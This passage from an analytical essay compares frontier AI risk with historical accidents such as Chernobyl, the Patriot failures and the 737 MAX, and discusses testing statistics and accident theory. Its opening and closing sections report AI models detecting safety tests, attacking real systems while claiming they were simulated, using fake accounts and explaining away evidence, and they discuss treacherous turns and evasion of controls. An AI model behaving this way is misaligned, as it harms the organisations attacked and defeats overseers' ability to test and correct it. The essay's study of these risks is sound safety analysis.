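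It is hard to guess whether a model that suspects it is being tested will look safer or more dangerous than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's concern that such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect, which would make it look safer. But Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. A model that takes more risks when it treats its environment as simulated could look more dangerous in a test than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

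This also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have really improved. Anthropic thinks changes in training have reduced biased reasoning, and has some experimental support for this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the rerun tests because of their training or because they suspected they were being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real internet, where the same statement would be false.

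In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model writes in its reasoning that the test is a simulation.

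## What the cases have in common and what they cannot prove

The table sets the six cases side by side, with a row for each of the Patriot's two failures.

| Case | Who lacked what | Whether anyone had it | What took the system outside its design envelope | Time to react | Harm | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH17, 2014 | The missile crew apparently did not know the target was an airliner | Yes. Air traffic controllers knew where it was | A launcher working alone beneath an airliner route | Not known | 298 deaths | No known change to the weapon. A court convicted three men |
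| Patriot, 1991 | Crews did not know how long they could safely run the computer | Partly. The Army's software office had the data to work it out | More than 100 hours of running, against faster targets than planned | None, because nothing on the screen looked wrong | 28 deaths | Corrected the clock software |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews did not know how loosely the computer defined a missile | Yes. Tests had shown it | About 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile | About a minute | 3 deaths | Added a consent control and restricted who could order firing |
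| Chernobyl, 1986 | Operators did not know that an emergency shutdown could raise the power | Yes, the designers, though not how large the effect could be | Low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn | Seconds once the shutdown began | About 30 early deaths, probably thousands later | New rods, extra absorbers, a faster shutdown system |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators did not know that the water gauge could rise while the reactor lost water | Yes. An engineer at the manufacturer had described it | A stuck valve and readings that training had not covered | About two hours | Half the core melted, with no detectable cancers expected | Operator training and control rooms |
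| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Designers did not know the yield, and forecasters did not know where fallout would drop from | No | A new kind of bomb with no tested range | Up to five hours before fallout reached Rongelap | About 665 islanders and 23 fishermen exposed, one of whom died that year | Public outcry contributed to the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests |
| AI incidents, 2026 | Developers did not know that test machines could reach the internet, or what the models would do there | No, though a check would have revealed some of the connections | Internet access in tests meant to be isolated | 10 to 34 hours in the Claude runs | Break-ins at several organisations, some deleted records | Tighter isolation, live monitoring, new tests |

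In five of the seven rows, somebody knew the missing fact or had the data to work it out. The exceptions are Castle Bravo and the AI incidents. Nobody in 1954 could have looked up how much energy the bomb would release. Anthropic could have found its open connection by testing for it, but it was harder to find out in advance what the models would do with the connection.

Makers who failed to tell users something they knew were often wrong about how those users would operate the technology. The Patriot's software office and the RBMK's designers both thought the dangerous conditions were unlikely, but operators created them for ordinary reasons, such as guarding an air base or waiting until the electricity grid could spare the reactor's power.

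Reaction time explains less than Perrow's idea of tight coupling would suggest, because extra time only helps people who have noticed that something is wrong. Reaction time mattered a great deal for the Patriot crews in 2003, but the operators at Three Mile Island had two hours, and Anthropic had longer.

The amount of harm doesn't match how little people knew either. Bravo's designers knew the least about their device, but far more people died at once on flight MH17, where somebody knew every fact needed to prevent the disaster.

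### Ding's rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks most research on military accidents starts too late. Normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organisations both focus on how armed forces use a system once they have it. His paper *Machine Failing* argues that the decisions that matter were often made years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

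Ding criticizes the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users try it near the end. If they find a display confusing, it is usually too late and too expensive to change. Users also have little chance to tell the programmers how they will use the system, so the programmers never hear about some dangerous uses. He proposes building software in short cycles and letting users try each version.

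He tests the theory on three accidents and one success. He chose accidents that other scholars already attribute to complexity or poor training, to make the test harder. In each accident, he looks for a known fault that came from the development process, did not add complexity and could not have been fixed by training. He also checks whether the development process caused the complexity or the poor training.

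The oldest case is the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Their combat system, Aegis, displayed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so they had to compare readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, but lost. He recalls that the Navy held only one meeting, a few hours long, to discuss the software specification. A competing explanation is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing. The crew may then have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude. That looks like one of Perrow's freak combinations, but Ding argues that designers should have foreseen it and added an alert.

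The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are his second case. In the third, the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had introduced the ship's touch-screen steering without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines. Sailors told investigators that they regularly switched the screens off to avoid moving the rudder by accident. But the crew were also exhausted and poorly trained, so other theories can explain part of this case too.

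The successful case is the software that planned flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force team had developed it in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission and that an error would have done less harm than in the other cases.

There is good evidence that design decisions contributed to these accidents, but much weaker evidence of how much they contributed. Ding describes the waterfall method as typical of military software, so many systems built that way must have caused no serious accident, including the Aegis systems on other ships. He does not compare them with the ones that did. All four cases are American, which he attributes to his access to records and interviewees.

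The theory fits the Patriot in 2003 very well, but some other cases in the table less well. At Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, designers had also locked in dangerous features years earlier, but the makers needed to inform the operators rather than learn from them. Consulting operators early would not have revealed what Chernobyl's control rods did. For MH17, the important decisions were where to send the launcher and whether to warn airlines. Bravo's designers helped run their own test, and AI developers test and retrain their models repeatedly, so neither case involves a waterfall process. Still, the misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built its exercises resembles the gap between client and contractor that worries Ding.

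### Why the cases cannot give a rate

All these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often that happens when people use technology they understand poorly. Other organisations may have used such technology for years without harming anyone, and no public inquiry would have recorded it.

Selecting only disasters also makes it hard to tell which features are dangerous. Suppose ten of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and people ignored a warning in nine of those ten. If they also ignored a warning in 891 of the 990 safe projects, the risk of disaster is one per cent whether or not a warning was ignored. If they did so in only 495 of the safe projects, the risk is about 1.8 per cent with an ignored warning and 0.2 per cent without one. The ten disasters are the same in both scenarios, so it is impossible to tell whether the warnings mattered without looking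 at the safe projects too.

The cases establish that accidents of this kind can happen, including to highly capable people, and show in detail how. A single accident is enough to refute the claim that trained experts would never let one happen. Showing that such accidents are likely requires a different kind of study.

A fair test would begin with a list of technologies, or of individual plants or ships, drawn up before anyone checked which had suffered accidents. Researchers would then score how well people understood each one, using documents written before any accident, since hindsight biases later ones. Such documents exist. For example, Congress's auditors criticised the testing of Aegis in a report based on interviews that ended months before the *Vincennes* fired. The researchers would also need to measure how much people used each technology, and to include well-understood technologies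 of similar power for comparison. Perrow cites a study that did some of this, but only for the petroleum industry.

Rarity would remain a problem. Suppose a technology has run n times without a disaster, and the true chance of one is p each time. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives, for small p:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, n uses without an accident exclude only accident rates higher than 3/n, with about 95 per cent confidence. Sixty years without an accidental nuclear explosion would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to about 5 per cent a year.

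One solution is to count a milder and more common event. For example, pulse oximeters are clips that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* reports that they reduced episodes of low oxygen during and after surgery by 33 to 67 per cent in trials. None of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths. The milder event is a useful substitute only if it has the same causes as the deaths.

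### General anaesthesia

Doctors have put patients to sleep for surgery since the 1840s without fully knowing how the drugs work. For about a century, according to *From molecule to oblivion*, scientists assumed that anaesthetics acted on the fatty membranes of cells throughout the brain. Work published in 1978 helped persuade them that the targets were proteins. Researchers now know the main proteins involved, but in *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics*, Sugino, Okada and colleagues (2026) still describe how the drugs remove consciousness as unclear. Their results in mice suggest that drugs with similar outward effects can act differently in the brain. At doses that produced similar sedation, ketamine made about 18 per cent of the recorded excitatory neurons more active, compared with about 4 per cent for each of the other two anaesthetics they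 tested.

Early anaesthesia was not safe. In *Chloroform Deaths*, a pamphlet from about 1871, the Cincinnati surgeon Dawson quotes a rate of one death for every 2,723 uses of chloroform and one for every 23,204 uses of ether, though he thought the ether figure was too favourable. He also quotes records from eight English hospitals, which had given chloroform about 17,000 times by the mid-1860s with one death. Over the next five years the same hospitals gave it 7,500 times, and six patients died. Surgeons who relied on the earlier record would have thought chloroform almost harmless.

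Modern figures are much better. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. Deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell as follows:

| Period | Deaths per million anaesthetics |
|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 |

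The earliest figure is about one in 2,800, close to Dawson's rate for chloroform, though the two counts are not strictly comparable. Most of the improvement had come by the 1980s, while patients were getting sicker on average and before anyone could explain how the drugs made people unconscious.

*The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* gives more credit to the study of errors than to new equipment. Anaesthetists began investigating their mistakes systematically in the late 1970s and borrowed ideas from the safety research that followed Three Mile Island. The two influences are hard to separate because better monitors arrived in the same decades.

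The death rate from anaesthesia did not fall in poorer countries. Bainbridge and colleagues found that countries with a lower score on the United Nations' development index had 101 deaths per million in the 1970s and 1980s and 141 in the next two decades, when richer countries had 25. Doctors everywhere had the same incomplete theory of how anaesthetics work, so the theory cannot explain the difference. Training, monitoring and equipment are more likely reasons.

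Anaesthesia therefore shows that people can use a powerful technology safely without understanding its mechanism. Anaesthetists know a great deal about how the drugs behave, including what dose a patient needs and what tends to go wrong. Someone watches the patient throughout and can change the dose. Not knowing the mechanism would matter for safety only if it left anaesthetists unaware of some dangerous behaviour, as the operators at Chernobyl were.

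### Commercial aviation

Airliners are powerful and complicated, and their makers once understood them much less well, as the Comet crashes of 1954 showed. Flying is now extremely safe. Trust Radio's *51 accidents recorded out of 38.7m flights in 2025* gives figures from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, of one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

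Figures for single years are less reliable. In July 2026 ICAO reported that fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, or from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 260 of the 2025 deaths came from one Air India crash at Ahmedabad. Airways reports that IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before. The two organisations presumably define their categories differently, and with numbers this small a few crashes can reverse the trend.

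Aviation is a weaker counterexample than anaesthesia because engineers eventually worked out how most aircraft failures happened. It shows that an industry can close its knowledge gaps, but a great many fatal crashes occurred while it was doing so.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the main exception in aviation's recent safety record. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, together killed 346 people. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates that the aircraft had by then had about two catastrophic accidents per million flights. That is roughly ten times IATA's current rate for fatal accidents, although a rate based on two crashes is very uncertain.

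The aircraft's new engines were larger and positioned differently, which affected its handling. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

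The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes how this information failed to reach the people who needed it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could activate MCAS.

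In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later the company asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

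Those officials depended heavily on what Boeing told them. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. If so, compliance was poor evidence that the aircraft was safe. A regulator can only examine a new function properly if it knows what the function does, and delegation made it easier for Boeing to keep that knowledge to itself.

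People did not act quickly enough after the first crash either. The day before that crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable the system. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the switches, so the next crew did not know the remedy. The Belfer Center's *How to Deal with Increasingly Complex Safety-Critical Technologies* compares this with the incident at Davis-Besse that preceded Three Mile Island.

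Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that an FAA risk analysis completed in early December 2018 predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for a fleet of 4,800 Max aircraft without a remedy. Spread evenly, that is about one every three years. The second crash came three months after the analysis, when the fleet was far smaller, so the FAA was either unlucky or had underestimated the danger. According to Aerospace America, the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying because it thought an emergency directive issued soon after the first crash was sufficient.

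Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the American grounding lasted more than 18 months. Daily Maverick reports that the FAA then required MCAS to use data from two sensors. Aviation's usual way of learning eventually worked, since investigators found the cause and regulators could ground every aircraft of the type, but it didn't work soon enough to prevent the second crash.

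### Learning from small accidents

Anaesthesia and aviation both became safer by learning from their failures, which they could do because each failure did limited harm. An anaesthetic accident usually harms one patient. An airliner crash may kill a few hundred people, but the industry and everyone else can still investigate it. If people need ten accidents to learn how to run a technology, about ten people die in the operating theatre, or perhaps a couple of thousand in the air, but nobody would accept ten accidents on the scale of Chernobyl.

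To be useful as warnings, early accidents also have to resemble the later, larger ones. Davis-Besse and the flight before the first MAX crash both did. They were nearly ideal lessons, because people came close to disaster, recovered, and could have described what they had done, but the lessons did not reach the people who needed them. Small accidents let an industry learn with less harm, but someone still has to recognise what they mean and tell everyone else who runs the same machine.

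A mild early experience can even make people less careful. That happened to the Army after the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, and to Bravo's planners after the 1952 test seemed to produce little fallout.

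## Whether AI belongs in the same class

The case for putting advanced AI in the same class as reactors, missile batteries and hydrogen bombs has four premises:

1. Makers cannot predict a frontier AI model's behaviour from the way they built it.
2. Testing cannot make up for this.
3. People will use AI in conditions nobody has tested, and some of the failures could be catastrophic.
4. The accident record of earlier technologies is therefore a guide to what AI will do.

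The evidence is strongest on testing, where much of the argument is arithmetic, and weakest on how far the historical record applies to AI.

### Training instead of design

An engineer who writes an ordinary program decides what it should do in each case and can point to the line that makes it do so. The developers of a frontier model instead choose a structure, a huge body of data and a measure of success. A training process then gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output scores well.

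OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and no person chose any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) compares older and newer translation software. Older software worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then swapping in foreign words, and developers could check the result of each step. Newer software uses a single network for the whole job, so developers have no intermediate results to check.

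*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an example of how indirectly developers control what a model learns. While tidying up some code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Overnight, a model that was supposed to write uplifting text learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear reactors, which engineers build on well-established theory. This slightly overstates how well reactors are understood, since specialists still could not model the Chernobyl explosion accurately five years later, but the designers of Chernobyl's RBMK reactors did know what each part was for.

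Research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is the main reason to doubt this premise. In 2021 it looked unpromising. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that practical ways of explaining a model's behaviour were far off and might in some cases never be found. The standard view was that a single neuron, one of a network's simple units, mixes several unrelated concepts, so there was little point in asking what any one neuron does.

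Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

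These results weaken the premise but do not remove it. Even with a list of what each neuron does, people would not know how the neurons behave together. The operators at Three Mile Island knew what a relief valve and a pressurizer were, but they still misread how the two were interacting. If interpretability keeps improving, people may come to understand the parts of an AI system much better than their interactions. That would be progress, but AI would then be the kind of technology that Perrow's theory describes.

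Another objection is that people can use a technology safely without knowing how it works if they have enough experience with it, as anaesthetists have with ether. But ether acts on patients today as it did in 1850, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and experience with one model may not apply to the next.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, the number of failures could be as high as:

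100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000 a day

This is an upper limit. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that it is. The developer would need 300 million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day. The 30,000 failures would be tolerable if they were bad restaurant recommendations, but not if they were attacks on real companies.

Engineers met this problem long before AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why nobody certifies an airliner by testing alone. Catastrophic failures are supposed to be so unlikely that none occurs in the working life of an aircraft type, which means a rate of about one in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours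 would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

The even odds follow from a standard formula. If someone starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then sees n clean trials, the probability of m more clean trials is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a run of trials without a failure, the probability of getting through the same number of further uses without one is roughly a half. After 10,000 such trials, the probability of getting through 100 million further uses without a failure is about one in 10,000.

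A developer could fairly object that this starting point gives no special weight to the possibility that the dangerous behaviour is absent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers must justify that weight by understanding the system. If they have examined a design closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, then n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. A new aircraft system that has to run safely for 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs only 10,000 hours of tests. Each year's record then supports a prediction for the next.

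Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of understanding is not feasible for AI at present. They last revised their report in June 2025, before the recent interpretability results, but being able to describe what neurons do still falls far short of giving 95 per cent confidence that a model has no dangerous faults.

AI developers have some advantages over aircraft makers. They can run millions of tests cheaply, and they look for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random. A model used 100 million times a day also builds up a record of 700 million uses in a week. But Bloomfield and Rushby list several conditions for learning from such numbers. The tests must resemble actual use, the grading must be correct, and the future must be like the past. The first condition is in doubt because AI models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Learning from public use also exposes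 the public to whatever the tests missed.

A system can work well for a long time and still have a hidden fault. Hendrycks and colleagues describe KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers searching for weaknesses found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. Williams and Yampolskiy give an older example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began using controllers that adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Some worked smoothly for a long time and then suddenly made the machinery swing back and forth. While the machinery ran smoothly, the controller had received too little varied information to keep its model of the machinery accurate, so its settings had drifted. The problem appeared only when the controller was running a real plant, and designers had no way to predict it.

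Average performance can mislead people too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, suggests measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI in dangerous settings with simpler systems that engineers can fully check and that block harmful actions whatever the AI does. This is the best reply to the argument about testing, because people can trust the simpler systems without understanding the AI. It works less well where the safeguard also needs AI. For example, a device that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them. The safeguards must also have no gaps, and in 2026 several developers wrongly thought theirs had none.

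### Untested uses and large failures

Unlike a petrol generator, a general-purpose AI model hardly has a design envelope. Its makers offer it for almost anything, and customers find uses the makers never considered.

Some of the clearest examples come from Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. The paper also mentions the early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations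 to last more than a few turns.

These failures did limited damage. Arnold and Toner list several features of AI that could make others much worse. One is speed. An automated system can do harm before anyone notices. Automated trading probably played a part in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading after a sharp fall, so people at least know how to reduce this danger.

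Identical copies are harder to deal with. If 1,000 power stations each have their own control software and a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, about ten will fail each year, usually at different times, and the others can make up for them. If all 1,000 run the same model, and a single flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of stopping them all, the average is still ten failures a year, but in most years none fail and about once a century they all fail together. Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty 2024 update to a popular security program, which crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

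Copies also have an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can at once correct or withdraw every copy it runs. The Soviet authorities had to fit new control rods to their remaining reactors one by one. Developers lose this advantage when they release a model publicly, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Operators have some control over whether AI can access critical systems. They can refuse to connect a model to a power grid, for example, and a model that cannot send commands to the grid cannot easily black it out. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that AI could only do harm with the power people put directly in its control. The 2026 break-ins were an exception, because nobody had meant to give those models access to the systems they entered. The break-ins did little damage, though, and the claim that an AI accident could be catastrophic is still an extrapolation.

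### Accident theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, made one of the first detailed attempts to apply Perrow's theory to AI. He argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018) that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. They are complex, because nobody can fully follow what happens inside them, and tightly coupled, because they act fast. Extra safety features add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they encourage operators to trust the system too much.

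Maas also saw a problem with learning from incidents and near misses. People have to recognise a near miss before they can learn from it, and with an opaque system they may not know what one would look like. A team with a deadline has a reason not to report an oddity that seems trivial, and a company may keep quiet about an incident because the details could help its rivals.

Maas allowed for exceptions. A biased program that advises on prison sentences can do serious harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to spot a pattern. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which helps them share lessons. War has neither the slow pace nor the shared interest in safety, and Maas worried that opposing military systems might react to each other so fast that they started a "flash war".

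Arnold and Toner focus more on how accidents happen than on whether they are inevitable. They sort AI failures by cause. The system may meet unfamiliar conditions, its instructions may not capture what people wanted, or people may be unable to monitor and control it. Most of their examples are invented, though many are based on real events. In one, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake for human faces. The taxis then brake suddenly beside city buses that carry a singer's picture, causing thousands of collisions. A real system in China had already mistaken a face in a bus advertisement for a person.

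Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The first is availability, since almost anyone can obtain an AI model, unlike a nuclear reactor. The second is incompleteness, since people deploy AI even though it is accurate only up to a point. They thought AI would eventually cause normal accidents but did not expect fatal ones soon. They rated AI as complex but loosely coupled because few systems in early 2023 connected one model to another. That rating is already dated, because models now run for hours on their own and use other software.

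Hendrycks and colleagues also drew on research into high-reliability organisations. They recommend a strong safety culture, slow releases, and a focus on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. Much of this is sensible, but the research supports it only weakly, because it covered organisations that understood their technology, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that AI developers do not understand theirs.

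Other authors have turned from Perrow to Leveson's tradition of system safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from it for preventing harm from AI. Kroll and colleagues agree that a system can be unsafe even if its model is safe. They object to treating AI as a disaster in itself, which they think distracts from the organisations that build and use it.

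Much of this literature uses "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow did. He excluded Chernobyl and *Challenger* because he considered them avoidable, but Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as he had outlined, and Bloomfield and Rushby list both among the failures he identified. Better communication and stronger regulators could prevent many AI accidents if those accidents are like Chernobyl, but will help less if they are normal accidents in Perrow's sense, in which case people may have to keep AI out of some uses altogether.

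The break-ins of 2026 had features of both kinds of accident. In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, the open connection and the fictional company's unlucky name would each have been harmless without the other, which fits Perrow's account of accidents caused by interacting faults. But a simple check would have found the open connection.

None of these papers measures how often AI systems fail compared with other technologies. Most of their historical examples are disasters, so they share the selection problem that affects the accident record. They show that the ways earlier accidents happened could recur with AI, but they cannot show how often.

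### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the way electricity did. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model can be invented suddenly, but that building products with it and getting people to change their habits can only happen gradually.

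In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as whether to release a prisoner. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check, and regulators often restrict their use.

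On this view, people will usually discover that a system is dangerous while the stakes are still low. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them or breaks traffic laws, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety pays. Of four companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was known as the most careful and did best, while Cruise and Uber had accidents and gave up. This is a small sample, but it shows that carelessness can be bad for business.

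O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that AI systems able to improve themselves would not be an exception to the pattern of slow spread.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response published on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier inventions, because a technology can arrive slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it.

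In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he agrees with them about jobs but is far more worried about the risks, because AI can develop dangerous new abilities that even its developers did not expect.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. It therefore argues for countering misuse through resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other targets so that they can withstand an attack and recover. It favours this over restricting models, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

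The same concession seems to apply to some accidents. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 were still being tested, so how quickly customers adopted them made no difference. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from using it and much less from developing it. They listed a few ways their optimism about accidents could prove wrong, including an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself. But they treated that case as misalignment, and called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

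They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare the risk to an asteroid that in early 2025 astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the matter. The distinction is useful, but it does not make the risk small, and astronomers took the asteroid seriously while they were still measuring it.

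Narayanan and Kapoor say that for accidents, AI should be compared with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. They argue that countries had no reason to race each other into unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident was local. But Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The nuclear power industry had both Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, so their view is less opposed to the accident argument than it first appears. They accept that AI will have accidents and expect people to have time to learn from them.

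### Systems that pursue their own ends

Other critics think that comparing AI with past accidents understates the danger. Unlike a reactor, which has no goals, a sufficiently capable misaligned AI might behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, and might look for ways around its safety controls.

The argument starts with training, in which developers reward behaviour that looks right, and a model may come to pursue something slightly different that earned the same reward. Kroll and colleagues cite a simple case, a program that American hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill people were. The program had no intentions, and it predicted cost very well, but less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so it underestimated their needs.

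A more capable system could also plan. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and a system that has been switched off can achieve very few. A planning system might therefore resist control even if it had no hostility towards people. If it understood that it was being tested, it might behave well until it no longer had to, which Grey and Segerie (2025) call a "treacherous turn". Their paper, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treats misalignment as a main category of risk and accidents as something that makes every category worse. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise discuss "rogue AIs" separately from organisational accidents.

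Such harm would still count as an accident, so the critics' point is about the remedies. The rule of three assumes that tests are a fair sample of later behaviour, and a system that behaves differently when tested breaks that assumption. Back-up systems help against random faults because two are unlikely to fail together, but an AI that is looking for a way past them may defeat both. Industries learn from accidents that they survive, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn from a catastrophe that permanently ended human control.

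Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can address by looking inside a model, using other AI systems to help catch deception, and placing further defences around it. They also think that systems trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. An essay published by AIhub objects to the language of autonomy. Saying that a program "decided" to delete a company's working systems can hide the fact that people set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use.

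That is a fair warning about blame, but a machine can still do harm when people are responsible for it, just as a badly trained guard dog can still bite.

The evidence from 2026 falls between the two views. The Claude models explained away evidence, which no reactor could do, but Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise. So far, AI has been harder to contain than an ordinary machine, but it has not shown the long-term scheming that the critics fear most.

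Harm from a misaligned AI is accidental, but developers have to design defences as if against sabotage, because the system may search for gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this "security mindset" for AI developers. OpenAI continually probes its own containment, which is a step in that direction.

### Causes that are neither accident nor misuse

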